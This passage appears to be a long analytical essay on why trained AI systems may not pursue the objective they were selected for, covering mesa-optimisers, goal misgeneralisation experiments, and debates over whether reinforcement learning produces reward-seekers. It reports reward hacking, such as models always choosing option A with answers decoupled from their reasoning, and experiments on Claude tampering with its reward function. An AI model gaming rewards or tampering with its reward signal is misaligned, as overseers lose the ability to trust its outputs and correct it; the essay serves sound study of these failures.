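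Butlin adds that the account isn't meant to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act towards a goal instead of out of habit. A goal in Butlin's sense therefore differs from a pursued goal, which depends on how the system would behave if circumstances changed. The copy could pursue an outcome as well as the original does.

### A language model with both histories

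Language models usually go through both kinds of learning. Pre-training resembles supervised learning, because the feedback is the word that came next in the text, and the model's guess doesn't affect what follows. Butlin concludes that a model with only this training, such as the original GPT-3, is not an agent. Such a model can write long passages, with each word it produces becoming part of the input for the next, but it never learned to choose a word for the sake of later ones.

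InstructGPT is GPT-3 trained further by reinforcement learning, based on people's judgements of its responses. Whether it has a goal by Butlin's criterion depends on what counts as one output. If an output is a whole response, the model is rewarded for it and then given an unrelated prompt, so the response doesn't affect what the model faces next. If each word is an output, early words affect what the model can write next, and training credits them for this through the reward at the end. This resembles Monte Carlo control, which credits each action with the total reward that came after it. Butlin counts that method as sufficient for agency, so the word-by-word reading seems to give the model a goal, but one that extends only to the end of the response. Training over whole conversations would extend it further.

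The earlier functions may remain alongside that goal. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that pre-training favours probable continuations even when they are false, while fine-tuning, the further training that follows, tends to select against false or incoherent outputs because they are false or incoherent. If a prompt opens with a popular myth, pre-training favours repeating the myth and fine-tuning favours correcting it. Garson sees nothing wrong with such conflicts. For instance, an antibody may have evolved to attack foreign particles and then, through selection within the body, acquired the function of attacking healthy tissue.

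Giving priority to the later function settles only which function the model has now. Biologists give it priority with the penguin's flippers, and *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) makes a similar case using Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. By the same reasoning, if the latest round of training had rewarded repeating the myth, that would be the model's current function.

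Reinforcement learning is also weak evidence that a system is an agent in any richer sense. Many systems trained this way affect their own future training data through their behaviour, which might lead them to take a longer view, but *think carefully before calling rl policies agents* judges that this is "not strong evidence". Butlin has become cautious about some systems too. The abstract of a later paper, listed on PhilPeople, says that language agents, which combine a language model with tools for acting, are not obviously agents at all, because they select their outputs by querying a language model.

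### The chance duplicate

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical replica of himself that forms by chance when particles collide. Software could have such a double too, if a faulty disk filled with random digits that happened to match the recommender's weights exactly. This is logically possible, though so improbable that it will never happen.

The duplicate gives every video the same probability as the original when run on the same hardware and software, and it too shows the serial on the night of the flood. But no search tested it or kept it for anything, so on the selected-effects theory it has no function and can't malfunction. Dretske made the same point with a car that a freak storm assembles in a junkyard. Its fuel gauge doesn't move, but it isn't broken, because nobody designed it to measure fuel. Butlin likewise accepts that Swampman would not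 at first be an agent.

Many people find such conclusions hard to believe, especially when they concern minds. Coelho Mollo (2023) argues in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some language models, particularly those trained on human feedback, have the kind of causal history that gives words their meaning. A chance duplicate of such a model would write the same sentences without that history. Davies's rival theory allows duplicates to have functions, because it defines a function as a contribution to what a larger system can do. On this view, according to a summary of *Norms of Nature* at Penn Libraries, the mammalian eye would have the function of perceiving even if selection had never favoured it.

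No one needs to settle this disagreement to predict what the duplicate will recommend. If W is the full set of weights, I is the input and H is the history, then

P(output | W, I, H) = P(output | W, I).

Once the weights and the input are fixed, the history makes no further difference to the output. This holds for the original too.

History is still useful in practice, because nobody can predict what a network will do in every situation by reading its billions of weights. Knowing that training rewarded viewing time is a good reason to expect the recommender to suggest long videos, since searches with that score tend to produce weights that lead to long viewing. But this is evidence about the weights, and tests of the finished system can outweigh it, because one search can produce systems as different as the coin-seeker and the right-runner. The same reasoning would correctly predict the duplicate's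 behaviour, even though the duplicate doesn't have that history.

The duplicate lacks only the standard that comes from selection. If the company installed it to sell subscriptions, it would still fall short of the company's aim whenever it showed the serial instead of the trailer. The viewer by the river would still need the flood warning just as much.

### The missing premise

The step from selection to obligation looks like this:

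1. Training selected the recommender for keeping viewers on the site.
2. Therefore, the recommender ought to keep viewers on the site.

Training may have selected a system for some behaviour, but it doesn't follow that the system ought to behave that way. The first claim is about what caused the behaviour, not about what anyone has reason to do. The conclusion would follow if systems ought to do whatever training selected them for, but that is false as a general rule. If criminals train a model to write emails that trick people out of their savings, its success in training gives nobody a reason to let it continue.

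A narrower premise is "the company intends the recommender to do whatever training selected it for". This supports only a weaker conclusion, that by the company's standard the recommender ought to keep viewers on the site. Whether the premise is true depends only on what the company intends, and here it is false because the company wants subscriptions.

One could reach a conclusion about what ought to happen, all things considered, by adding that there is more reason for the recommender to keep this viewer watching than to do anything else. But that addition would be enough by itself, making the first statement unnecessary. If there is more reason to keep the viewer watching, that is true whether or not training selected the recommender for doing so, and it would be equally true for the chance duplicate.

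What a system was selected for affects what ought to happen only if some reason for action depends on it. Suppose a hospital promises its nurses that a new alarm will do what its developers selected it for, which is to sound when a patient's oxygen level falls. The nurses rely on this and check their patients less often. If a promise that people rely on ought to be kept unless something outweighs it, and nothing does here, then the alarm ought to sound. The nurses can learn from the training history what the hospital promised, but the obligation comes from the promise and their reliance on it. The hospital bears that obligation, so if the alarm stops working, it has to repair the alarm or tell the nurses to resume their checks.

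## Why a selected system need not pursue the objective that selected it

A system's training history can't establish what it ought to do, but may be evidence of what it will pursue. Hubinger and colleagues, who used the bottle cap to separate a system's purpose from its goal, argued in 2019 that a system can clearly have a goal that differs from the objective it was selected for. If a search kept a controller because it touched coins, the controller may therefore be pursuing something else, even though it seems natural to expect it to pursue coins.

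### An optimiser made by an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two optimisers. One is the training procedure, or base optimiser, which compares settings of a network's parameters by a criterion called the base objective. In reinforcement learning this is usually the expected total reward. The other optimiser may arise inside the network. If the network evaluates several plans by predicting their results and selects the one that ranks highest by some standard it represents internally, it is an optimiser too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and its standard the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever standard led the network to do well in training.

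Training might produce a network that plans because planning copes well with variety. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a rough model. Suppose that training can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself in each new situation uses up f(x) of those bits. If there are N kinds of situation and each needs a completely different policy, training has to divide the rest among them, so each situation receives

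(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Let P be 10,000, and suppose that a 20-bit internal search costs 5,000. With ten kinds of situation, a network that doesn't search receives 1,000 bits for each, and a network that does receives only 520. With 1,000 kinds, the figures are 10 and 25, so the network that searches does better. Real situations overlap, which makes the comparison less clear-cut.

The next step concerns what training can compare. Let θ be the parameters and π_θ the policy that the network follows with those parameters. If training finds the best parameters and the network plans perfectly, then

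θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

The base objective O_base scores the policy, not the mesa-objective O_mesa that produced it. Two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour in every training case therefore result in the same score, even if they would make the network behave differently elsewhere.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so the agent earns the same reward whether its objective is to reach a door or to reach something red. If the doors are then changed to blue and other red objects are placed in the maze, an agent with the second objective will skilfully navigate to those objects instead of the door.

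More informative training cases don't always determine which goal an agent learns. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the reward depends on the lamp. The delay lets the training data show that the reward comes from the lamp and not from the button press. But an agent that values lamplight and an agent that values button presses will both press the button as often as they can. Since training selects only on behaviour, it doesn't favour either agent.

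Many objectives besides the base objective usually fit the same training cases, and some are likely to be simpler or easier to compute. A robot selected for cleaning floors might instead value sweeping dusty floors, and would then scatter the dust again if it could, to have more to sweep. Another might value having dust in its vacuum cleaner, and would clean floors only because the dust is there. It might also vacuum the soil out of a potted plant.

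### If the system runs on habits

Hubinger and colleagues use a third term, the behavioural objective, for the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise, or more precisely, the one that a perfect method of inferring rewards from behaviour would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in this sense, because it always maximises an objective that equals 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. But this objective cannot be used to predict what the cap will do, because one would have to know that already to write the objective down. A behavioural objective is informative only if it correctly predicts behaviour that was not used to infer it.

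The argument about mesa-objectives assumes that the network searches internally. Many trained networks may instead follow learned rules of thumb, such as "press right unless there is a pit". Hubinger and colleagues expected search to give a system's behaviour a coherent direction, but acknowledged in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

Part of the argument still applies to those networks. Training compares behaviour in the training cases, so two sets of habits that produce the same behaviour there will score equally, just as two mesa-objectives would. But it no longer follows that the system will competently bring about some other outcome when conditions change. An agent that plans how to reach red objects will look for a way round a new obstacle, while one with a habit of turning left at red doors may turn left into a wall.

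*Goal misgeneralisation* is the usual name for cases where a system stays competent in a new setting but its goal turns out to be wrong. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* requires that the system could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but that its behaviour there fits some other goal instead. An agent that merely gets stuck doesn't meet this definition. The definition doesn't require the system to search internally or represent a goal.

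### What happened when the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues provided the first experimental demonstrations in 2021, with the CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level when the coin was somewhere else. In training, the coin had always been beside the wall at the right-hand end. The training levels otherwise varied greatly, so the agents had learned to deal with enemies and obstacles in general, and they still avoided them in the test.

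The agents could have been heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through to the other side. This is good evidence that the agents were moving right rather than heading for the wall.

The training method also produces a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the agent's learning. The critic's estimate was highest when the character was just left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The same rewards had therefore produced a critic that favoured positions beside the wall and a policy that ran past it, and neither had learned to favour the coin. It would be misleading to assign the whole system a single goal.

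Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to use keys to open chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. The agents were rewarded only for opening chests, but keys were scarce, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the mazes instead had twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. None of these experiments shows that an agent had become a mesa-optimiser, as the researchers pointed out.

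In the coin game, moving the coin in 2% of training levels helped, and moving it more often helped more. The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other tasks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* used three small maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and the proxy goal called for different behaviour, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% of these levels to learn the intended goal in two of the games and 1% in the third.

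The researchers also tried methods that repeat the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. If an agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, those are the levels where the cheese is somewhere else. In the cheese game, 1% was enough for all of these methods. But they can't repeat a level they have never encountered, and some did badly in the game with keys and chests because they misjudged the best achievable score.

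### Correct feedback is not enough

The boat that circled for points in CoastRunners did what its reward favoured, so a better reward might have fixed it. The reward in the coin game has no such error to correct. Hubinger and colleagues would call the boat's problem one of outer alignment, because the base objective didn't match what the designers wanted. Inner alignment is the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective.

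*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an example in which the feedback was correct. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it didn't know at the start. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot that took the right route often accompanied it, and the agent learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and did far worse than if it had moved at random. It could observe its own penalties, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

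The problem can also arise without reinforcement learning. Researchers gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression such as "x + y − 3". Each example had two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. When the researchers then asked for 6 + 2, the model often replied, "What's 6?" The examples were all correct, but they fit the rule "ask at least one question first" as well as they fit "ask for what you don't know".

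These cases show that a correct specification doesn't guarantee that a system will learn the intended goal. They are weak evidence of how often this failure occurs, because researchers designed many of them to produce it.

### Always option A

More recent experiments have reproduced the pattern in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, then trained models on them by reinforcement learning. The reward accurately reflected whether each answer was correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

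The researchers then shuffled the options in 135 new questions. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A on 94% of the questions, up from 26%. Some of the larger Qwen2.5 models remained accurate after the same training. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since one of them was smaller than the Llama model.

Many of the affected models still wrote out a calculation that reached the right number, then chose A even when that number was next to a different letter. In Qwen2.5-3B, an automatic judge found this mismatch in 66% of the test answers, compared with 6% after training with shuffled options. A simpler check, which compared the final number in the model's working with the correct one, found it in 19%, compared with none after training with shuffled options. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction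 was the same with both methods.

It would be an exaggeration to say that these models had the goal of choosing A. Mishra and colleagues gave the most susceptible model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a choice between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This was only one prompt, but the swap shows that the model had learned a habit of choosing by position, which someone who saw only the first arrangement could easily have mistaken for a preference for harm.

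The habit of choosing A was sometimes hard to remove. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, several models behaved almost normally on mathematics, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions about other subjects, such as biology and management.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which they could watch training select between policies. They first taught a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer each question as one of two characters, with about equal probability. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The A and B questions were identical apart from their labels. The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on A questions alone, after which it answered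 as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

The set-up is artificial, but the mathematics behind it adds something to the earlier comparison of tied controllers. Let a system follow policy i with probability w_i, where w_i is proportional to e^(η_i) and training adjusts the numbers η_i. Let r_i be the average reward of policy i and r̄ the average over the whole mixture. Idealised gradient ascent changes η_i at the rate w_i(r_i − r̄). If policies i and j both earn the highest reward r*, it follows that

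d/dt ln(w_i/w_j) = (w_i − w_j)(r* − r̄).

The right side is positive if policy i starts out more likely and some of the mixture still earns less than r*. So the more likely policy increases its lead, although both earn the same reward. If right-runners started out nine times as common as coin-seekers, this kind of training would raise the ratio above nine, whereas a quantiliser or best-of-n sampling would leave it at nine.

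### Did evolution fail to instil its objective?

People often cite natural selection as a precedent. Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a base optimiser and the human brain to a mesa-optimiser. Selection favoured brains that helped spread their owners' genes, yet few people care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call this no more than an "evocative analogy", and biologists disagree about whether evolution has an objective.

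Average fitness need not rise under natural selection. R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", from 1930, seems to imply that it always does, because the theorem is roughly that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, and a variance is never negative. The Price equation shows how average fitness can still fall. Let the trait be fitness itself, measured as the number of offspring w, with average w̄. The reweighting factor is then w/w̄, and the selection term is Cov(w/w̄, w) = Var(w)/w̄, which is never negative. But the transmission term can be negative and large enough to outweigh it.

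Suppose that trees copy themselves exactly, and that a fraction t of the trees in a wood are tall. Tall trees shade the whole wood, so a short tree leaves 10 − 6t offspring. A tall tree gets more light and leaves 11 − 6t. When half the trees are tall, short trees leave 7 offspring and tall trees leave 8, so average fitness is 7.5. In the next generation, 53.3% of the trees are tall. Selection has directly raised average fitness by about 0.03, but the extra shade has lowered every tree's fitness by 0.2, so the average drops to 7.33. Tall trees always leave one more offspring than short ones, so they eventually take over, and average fitness falls from 10 when all the trees are short to 5 when all are tall. George Price argued in 1972 that Fisher's theorem concerns only the part of the change in average fitness that selection causes directly, which in this example is the increase of 0.03.

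Individual organisms are better candidates for maximisers than whole populations. The biologist Alan Grafen derived mathematical links between changes in gene frequencies and organisms that act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness, which includes their effects on the reproduction of relatives. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), holds that it can be reasonable to treat an organism as an agent with a goal if its traits evolved because they all contribute to one overall end. He is more sceptical about treating natural selection itself as an agent, partly because selection does not, in general, maximise anything. These "as if" claims concern the behavioural objective, so a plant may act as if it were maximising its inclusive fitness without representing any objective.

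In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. They carry out whatever tendencies helped their ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those tendencies still help. One of his examples is ice cream, which appeals to tastes that evolved for foods like honey and meat. Hubinger and colleagues explain why acting on such tendencies would take less computation than pursuing fitness directly. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing in twenty years. A child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation.

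In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution to support their prediction that an AI system will end up with preferences its makers neither intended nor foresaw. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book rests on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence.

Pope (2023) raises a more specific objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which argues against using human history to predict a sudden leap in AI abilities. Evolution selects genes, and genes set up a brain that then does its own learning. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Death then erases most of what it learned, and evolution takes one small step. In AI training, gradient descent instead adjusts the same network that will later act, so it shapes behaviour directly.

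Pope also rejects the comparison between modern humans and an agent whose coin has moved. People today learned their preferences while growing up in a world with contraceptives, rather than learning them on the savanna and carrying them into that world. In terms of the coin game, they are like a second controller trained from scratch on different levels, not like the first controller tested on those levels.

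Pope is right that these differences undermine the parallel. Because of them, we can't reliably use human birth rates to estimate how often gradient descent will produce the wrong goal. But shaping behaviour directly doesn't guarantee that a system learns the intended goal. In the coin game, gradient descent acted directly on the agents, with no evolved learner in between, and they still ran past the coin. Experiments like this one can support the case for caution without the comparison to evolution.

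Pope goes further and denies that evolution is any evidence. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers would learn nothing from it. In an exchange quoted in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that such a company would deserve attention if it had also built the world's most functional cars. Pope answered that the example was about two situations that look alike but have different causes. On the narrow question of goals, evolution does supply one case in which selection for an outcome produced creatures that mostly don't value it. This refutes the claim that selection always instils its own criterion, although that claim can also be refuted without evidence from evolution.

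Whether the human case counts as a failure is open to dispute. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was an enormous success by the standard of reproductive fitness. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* observed that people have far more babies than chance would produce and far fewer than they could, so calling the result a success or a failure is a matter of interpretation. Both points concern how successfully humans reproduce, and neither shows that people pursue the spread of their genes.

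### When the score is a good guide to the goal

A selection score is better evidence of the goal a system pursues when some training cases separate the intended goal from its substitutes, but the closer training came to the best possible result, the fewer such cases are needed. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and suppose the system's average is at most ε below the best achievable average. If a fraction α of the training cases separate the intended goal from a substitute, the average shortfall in those cases can't exceed ε/α. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.01, the limit is 1, so the system could fail in all of them. With α = 0.1, the limit is 0.1, so the system can't be consistently pursuing a substitute that would fall short by more than 0.1 on average in those cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a related result that when α is no greater than ε, a policy that always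 pursues the substitute can still count as near-optimal.

The training cases also have to vary in the features that distinguish one possible goal from another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so the agent couldn't rely on its location. But the line was always yellow, and when they offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Designers can add cases to separate any two explanations they have thought of, but it's hard to think of features that never changed. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, and that keeps booking restaurants when the user would prefer a video call.

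Finally, the system has to operate in conditions like those of its training, and its own success can change those conditions. In one game from the same paper, agents earned rewards for apples and penalties for meeting monsters, and could collect shields that destroyed monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so they learned to collect shields. When placed in 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step episodes.

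It is reasonable to say that a controller pursues coins if it was trained with coins in many different places, regularly met other round yellow objects that earned nothing, and now plays levels from the same generator. But a controller that sought whatever it believed would earn reward would also have gone for the coin every time, so this training does not rule out that one rival explanation.

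## When reinforcement learning produces a system that pursues reward

Adding more varied training levels can't rule out reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker that accurately predicts what will earn reward never scores below a coin-seeker, and it scores higher if the reward is wrong in some levels. This doesn't mean that enough reinforcement learning will always produce a system that pursues reward, even though textbooks define the method as learning to maximise a reward signal.

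In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that training a system with reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make it pursue reward. Turner had completed a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning while still believing that it did. The essay calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such a robot would rather get the reward for tidying a room that is still messy than have the room tidy and get no reward.

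### What reward does to a policy

The essay concerns policy-gradient training, which adjusts a network's parameters directly to make rewarded actions more likely. Let π(a|s) be the probability that a network with parameters θ takes action a in situation s. After an action that earns reward R, the simplest method of this kind, REINFORCE, changes the parameters by

Δθ = η·R·∇ ln π(a|s),

where η is the step size and ∇ ln π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. R affects only how far the parameters move. It isn't an input to the network, and if engineers delete the reward function after training, the network will behave exactly as before. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the everyday word makes it sound like something the agent must want.

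Suppose a game controller turns towards an object with probability p, and the log-odds of turning, ln(p/(1 − p)), are w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The input x₁ is 1 if the object is a coin and 0 otherwise, while x₂ is 1 if the controller predicts that touching the object will earn a reward and 0 otherwise. After a rewarded turn, the formula changes each weight by η·R·(1 − p)·x. If the controller does not predict rewards, x₂ is always 0, so w₂ never changes, however many coins it collects. If it later learns to predict rewards, its training will not yet have connected those predictions to its actions.

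This is the core of Turner's case, but the same formula shows where that case can fail. Suppose that x₂ is active whenever x₁ is, and that both weights start at zero. With η = R = 1, one rewarded turn raises both weights to 0.5, even though w₂ had no influence on that turn. When a rewarded object isn't a coin, the controller will now turn towards it 62% of the time, up from 50%. Turner originally wrote that policy-gradient methods reinforce the computations that came before the reward, but corrected this in November 2022 to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A prediction of reward can therefore gain influence without having caused any earlier choice, if it is active at the right time.

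### Three claims with different support

One of the three claims in Turner's argument is that training a system on reward does not, by definition, make reward its goal. The update formula is enough to show this, and so are the agents that ran past the coin. This claim also refutes the argument that training must produce reward optimisers because it selects for high reward. Training doesn't favour one goal over another if both always earn the same reward, as with the red doors in the maze.

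Another claim is that reward functions don't express goals. Turner regards a reward as part of a reinforcement schedule, a plan for strengthening some tendencies and not others, rather than a statement of how good an outcome is. Shaping rewards support this view, since an engineer may reward a boat for each metre of progress without caring about any particular metre. But a designer can also choose rewards that rank outcomes exactly as the designer would. The claim is right about how training uses rewards, but rewards can still be evidence of what the designer wanted.

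The remaining claim is a prediction that trained systems won't mainly seek reward. Turner expected some to value it, as some people do, but only as a secondary motive. The update formula can't establish this, because whether a system mainly seeks reward depends on what the network represents and on what happens during training.

Turner gave further reasons for the prediction. Mathematical guarantees that an algorithm will find the best policy assume far more exploration than a real agent can do. Value iteration, for example, passes the value of a distant reward back through every state that leads to it, until the policy leads the agent to the reward. If people learned this way, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually make everyone travel there. Real learners never try most of the actions available to them, and some of those actions would destroy them.

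The other reason is that an agent may come to value something else first. Suppose a robot already cares about putting rubbish away and understands that pressing its reward button would train it to press the button again. It would leave the button alone because it would foresee that pressing it would lead it to stop tidying. This is plausible for a robot with foresight and a settled goal, but such a robot might still want to control the button. Quintin Pope, quoted in the essay, suggested that it might do so to prevent changes to its values.

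### Agents that plan for reward

The case is weaker for agents that plan. A planning agent may predict the results of several sequences of actions, often by searching through a branching tree of possibilities, and choose the sequence with the highest

r̂₀ + γ·r̂₁ + γ²·r̂₂ + …,

where r̂ₜ is the predicted reward at step t and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Without these predictions, the agent could not choose at all. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans in this way with unlimited computing power, is a reward maximiser, but denies that real systems approach it as they improve. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

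Even a planner may not pursue the actual reward signal. Its predictions may be wrong, like those of the critic that favoured positions beside the wall. Its choice of plan also depends on what r̂ predicts. If r̂ predicts the recorded reward, and the planner could set that record to a million, doing so would score higher than any other plan. But if r̂ evaluates the state of the room, changing the record would not raise the plan's score, because the room would be no tidier.

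### What Turner conceded

Language models pose a more practical problem for the argument. Before reinforcement learning begins, they have already been trained on a lot of text about rewards, graders and AI systems that seek reward, so x₂ in the formula above can be active from the first step. Turner noted in 2022 that starting with a pre-trained language model would change the situation, but had not yet analysed how.

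Turner has since withdrawn one of the original arguments, which held that reward could become a system's main goal only if reward-seeking appeared early in training, when systems would not yet know about reward. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider direct reward optimisation more likely, partly because language models already have the concept of reward. They may also have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems always want reward, and may act on it once they regard themselves as clever AI systems. Turner also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

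But Turner still rejects the common view that "reward hacking" by language models has refuted the essay. The term covers two kinds of behaviour. One is gaming the specification, as when a model writes the expected test answers into its code instead of writing a program that works them out. The other is optimising the reward signal, as when a model overwrites its reward function so that it always returns the highest possible number. Almost all observed cases are of the first kind.

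A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a post about how reward-seeking might spread during training, distinguishes specification gamers from reward optimisers using the example of a health assistant whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and number of steps. An extreme specification gamer would force the user to exercise forever, while an extreme reward optimiser would set its own reward to infinity and no longer need the user's heart rate. Both outcomes would be terrible, but they would come from different goals.

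Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model had no strong tendency to tamper, but a system can pursue reward without tampering, by choosing whichever action it expects to score best. Turner acknowledges that there is no reliable test for this, since different motives can produce the same action. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating text about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else.

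Turner has also published conditions under which the prediction would fail. A paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication would have to describe a system that, when it must choose between increasing its reward and completing the task, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

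The last condition makes the prediction harder to falsify than the one in the original essay. A system that reliably gave up its task for reward but never touched the reward mechanism would be a reward optimiser by the 2022 definition, yet it would not falsify the newer prediction. Turner separately predicts that such behaviour could not arise without help from stereotypes about AI. Falsifying that would require evidence such as the same result in a model that had never read about AI.

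### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Whether reward-seeking spreads depends on whether it helps a model get more reward than it otherwise would. *Physics of RL* explores this with a deliberately simple model. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that include reasoning about how to get reward and those that rely on task-specific methods. Either kind of attempt could eventually reach a perfect score.

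Let p be the share of attempts with reward-seeking reasoning, S the average reward of those attempts and L the average reward of the others. The overall average is pS + (1 − p)L. If z is the log-odds of p, gradient ascent on that average changes z at the rate

dz/dt = κ·p(1 − p)·(S − L),

where κ sets the speed of learning. Reward-seeking grows only while S is greater than L. It can have this advantage from the start, or it can gain one because the model improves faster at it. In the post's model, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, so a rare strategy also gets less practice.

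Training on many environments changes the outcome if improvements carry over from one to another. A trick for passing one set of tests may be useless elsewhere, while the habit of asking what the grader checks may help almost everywhere. A rough calculation shows the effect. When p is small, the equation above implies that

1/p_start − 1/p_end = κ·A,

where A is the advantage S − L added up over training until the other methods catch up. Suppose reward-seeking starts in one attempt in 1,000, and κ·A is 50. The share then rises only to one in 950. But if each environment also passes on 5% of its change in z to every other, 381 environments make the habit spread 20 times as fast. That raises κ·A to 1,000, and reward-seeking takes off. If it had started in one attempt in 2,000, about 781 environments would be needed, assuming that the methods specific to each task don't transfer at all.

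Halving the starting share therefore roughly doubles the number of environments required. This relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, and *Physics of RL* reports such a line from its simulations. The post also includes less uniform cases, with environments placed at random in spaces of four or 100 dimensions and more transfer between nearby ones. More variety still led to more reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the alternatives.

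The conclusion depends mostly on these conditions, and the post presents it as a hypothesis. Its equations also apply to any other habit that helps in many environments. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic generalises well too, and is not a form of reward-seeking. Another wanted the model to include how hard a skill is to learn, since a network might not learn reward-seeking if it still had to learn each task anyway. The model also assumes that when a network gets better at a task without thinking about reward, the improvement doesn't help when it does think about reward. The post says this is probably unrealistic.

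The argument that training produces reward-seeking is strongest when the graders check something the instructions leave out. A model that works out what the graders check can then score higher than one that is just as competent but only does the stated task. If the graders check exactly what the instructions ask for, thinking about them may add little to the model's score.

### Forecasts from before training

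Data from real training runs support equations of this kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to predict which behaviours reinforcement learning would amplify, using only measurements made before training began. Its method compares several responses to the same prompt. If a behaviour's rewards are g standard deviations above those of the alternatives, its log-odds increase by κη·g per batch, where κη is a constant that depends on the training method. With κη = 0.02 and g = 0.5, for example, a behaviour would take about 460 batches to rise from 1% of responses to 50%, and about 920 if it started from 0.01%. Under this equation, rarity delays a behaviour much less than in the rough calculation above.

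The researchers estimated the constant from a single run, then used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. They also used the constant to predict whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. These predictions go further than the accounting by Soubki and colleagues, whose Price equation requires the updated model. But the method forecasts only behaviour, and it can't distinguish between two motives that produce the same behaviour because they have the same g.

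In these forecasts, the outcome depends on the starting model as well as the reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which tendencies already common before reinforcement learning gain the most from it. Developers might therefore prevent reward-seeking more effectively by making it rarer before reinforcement learning than by correcting it afterwards.

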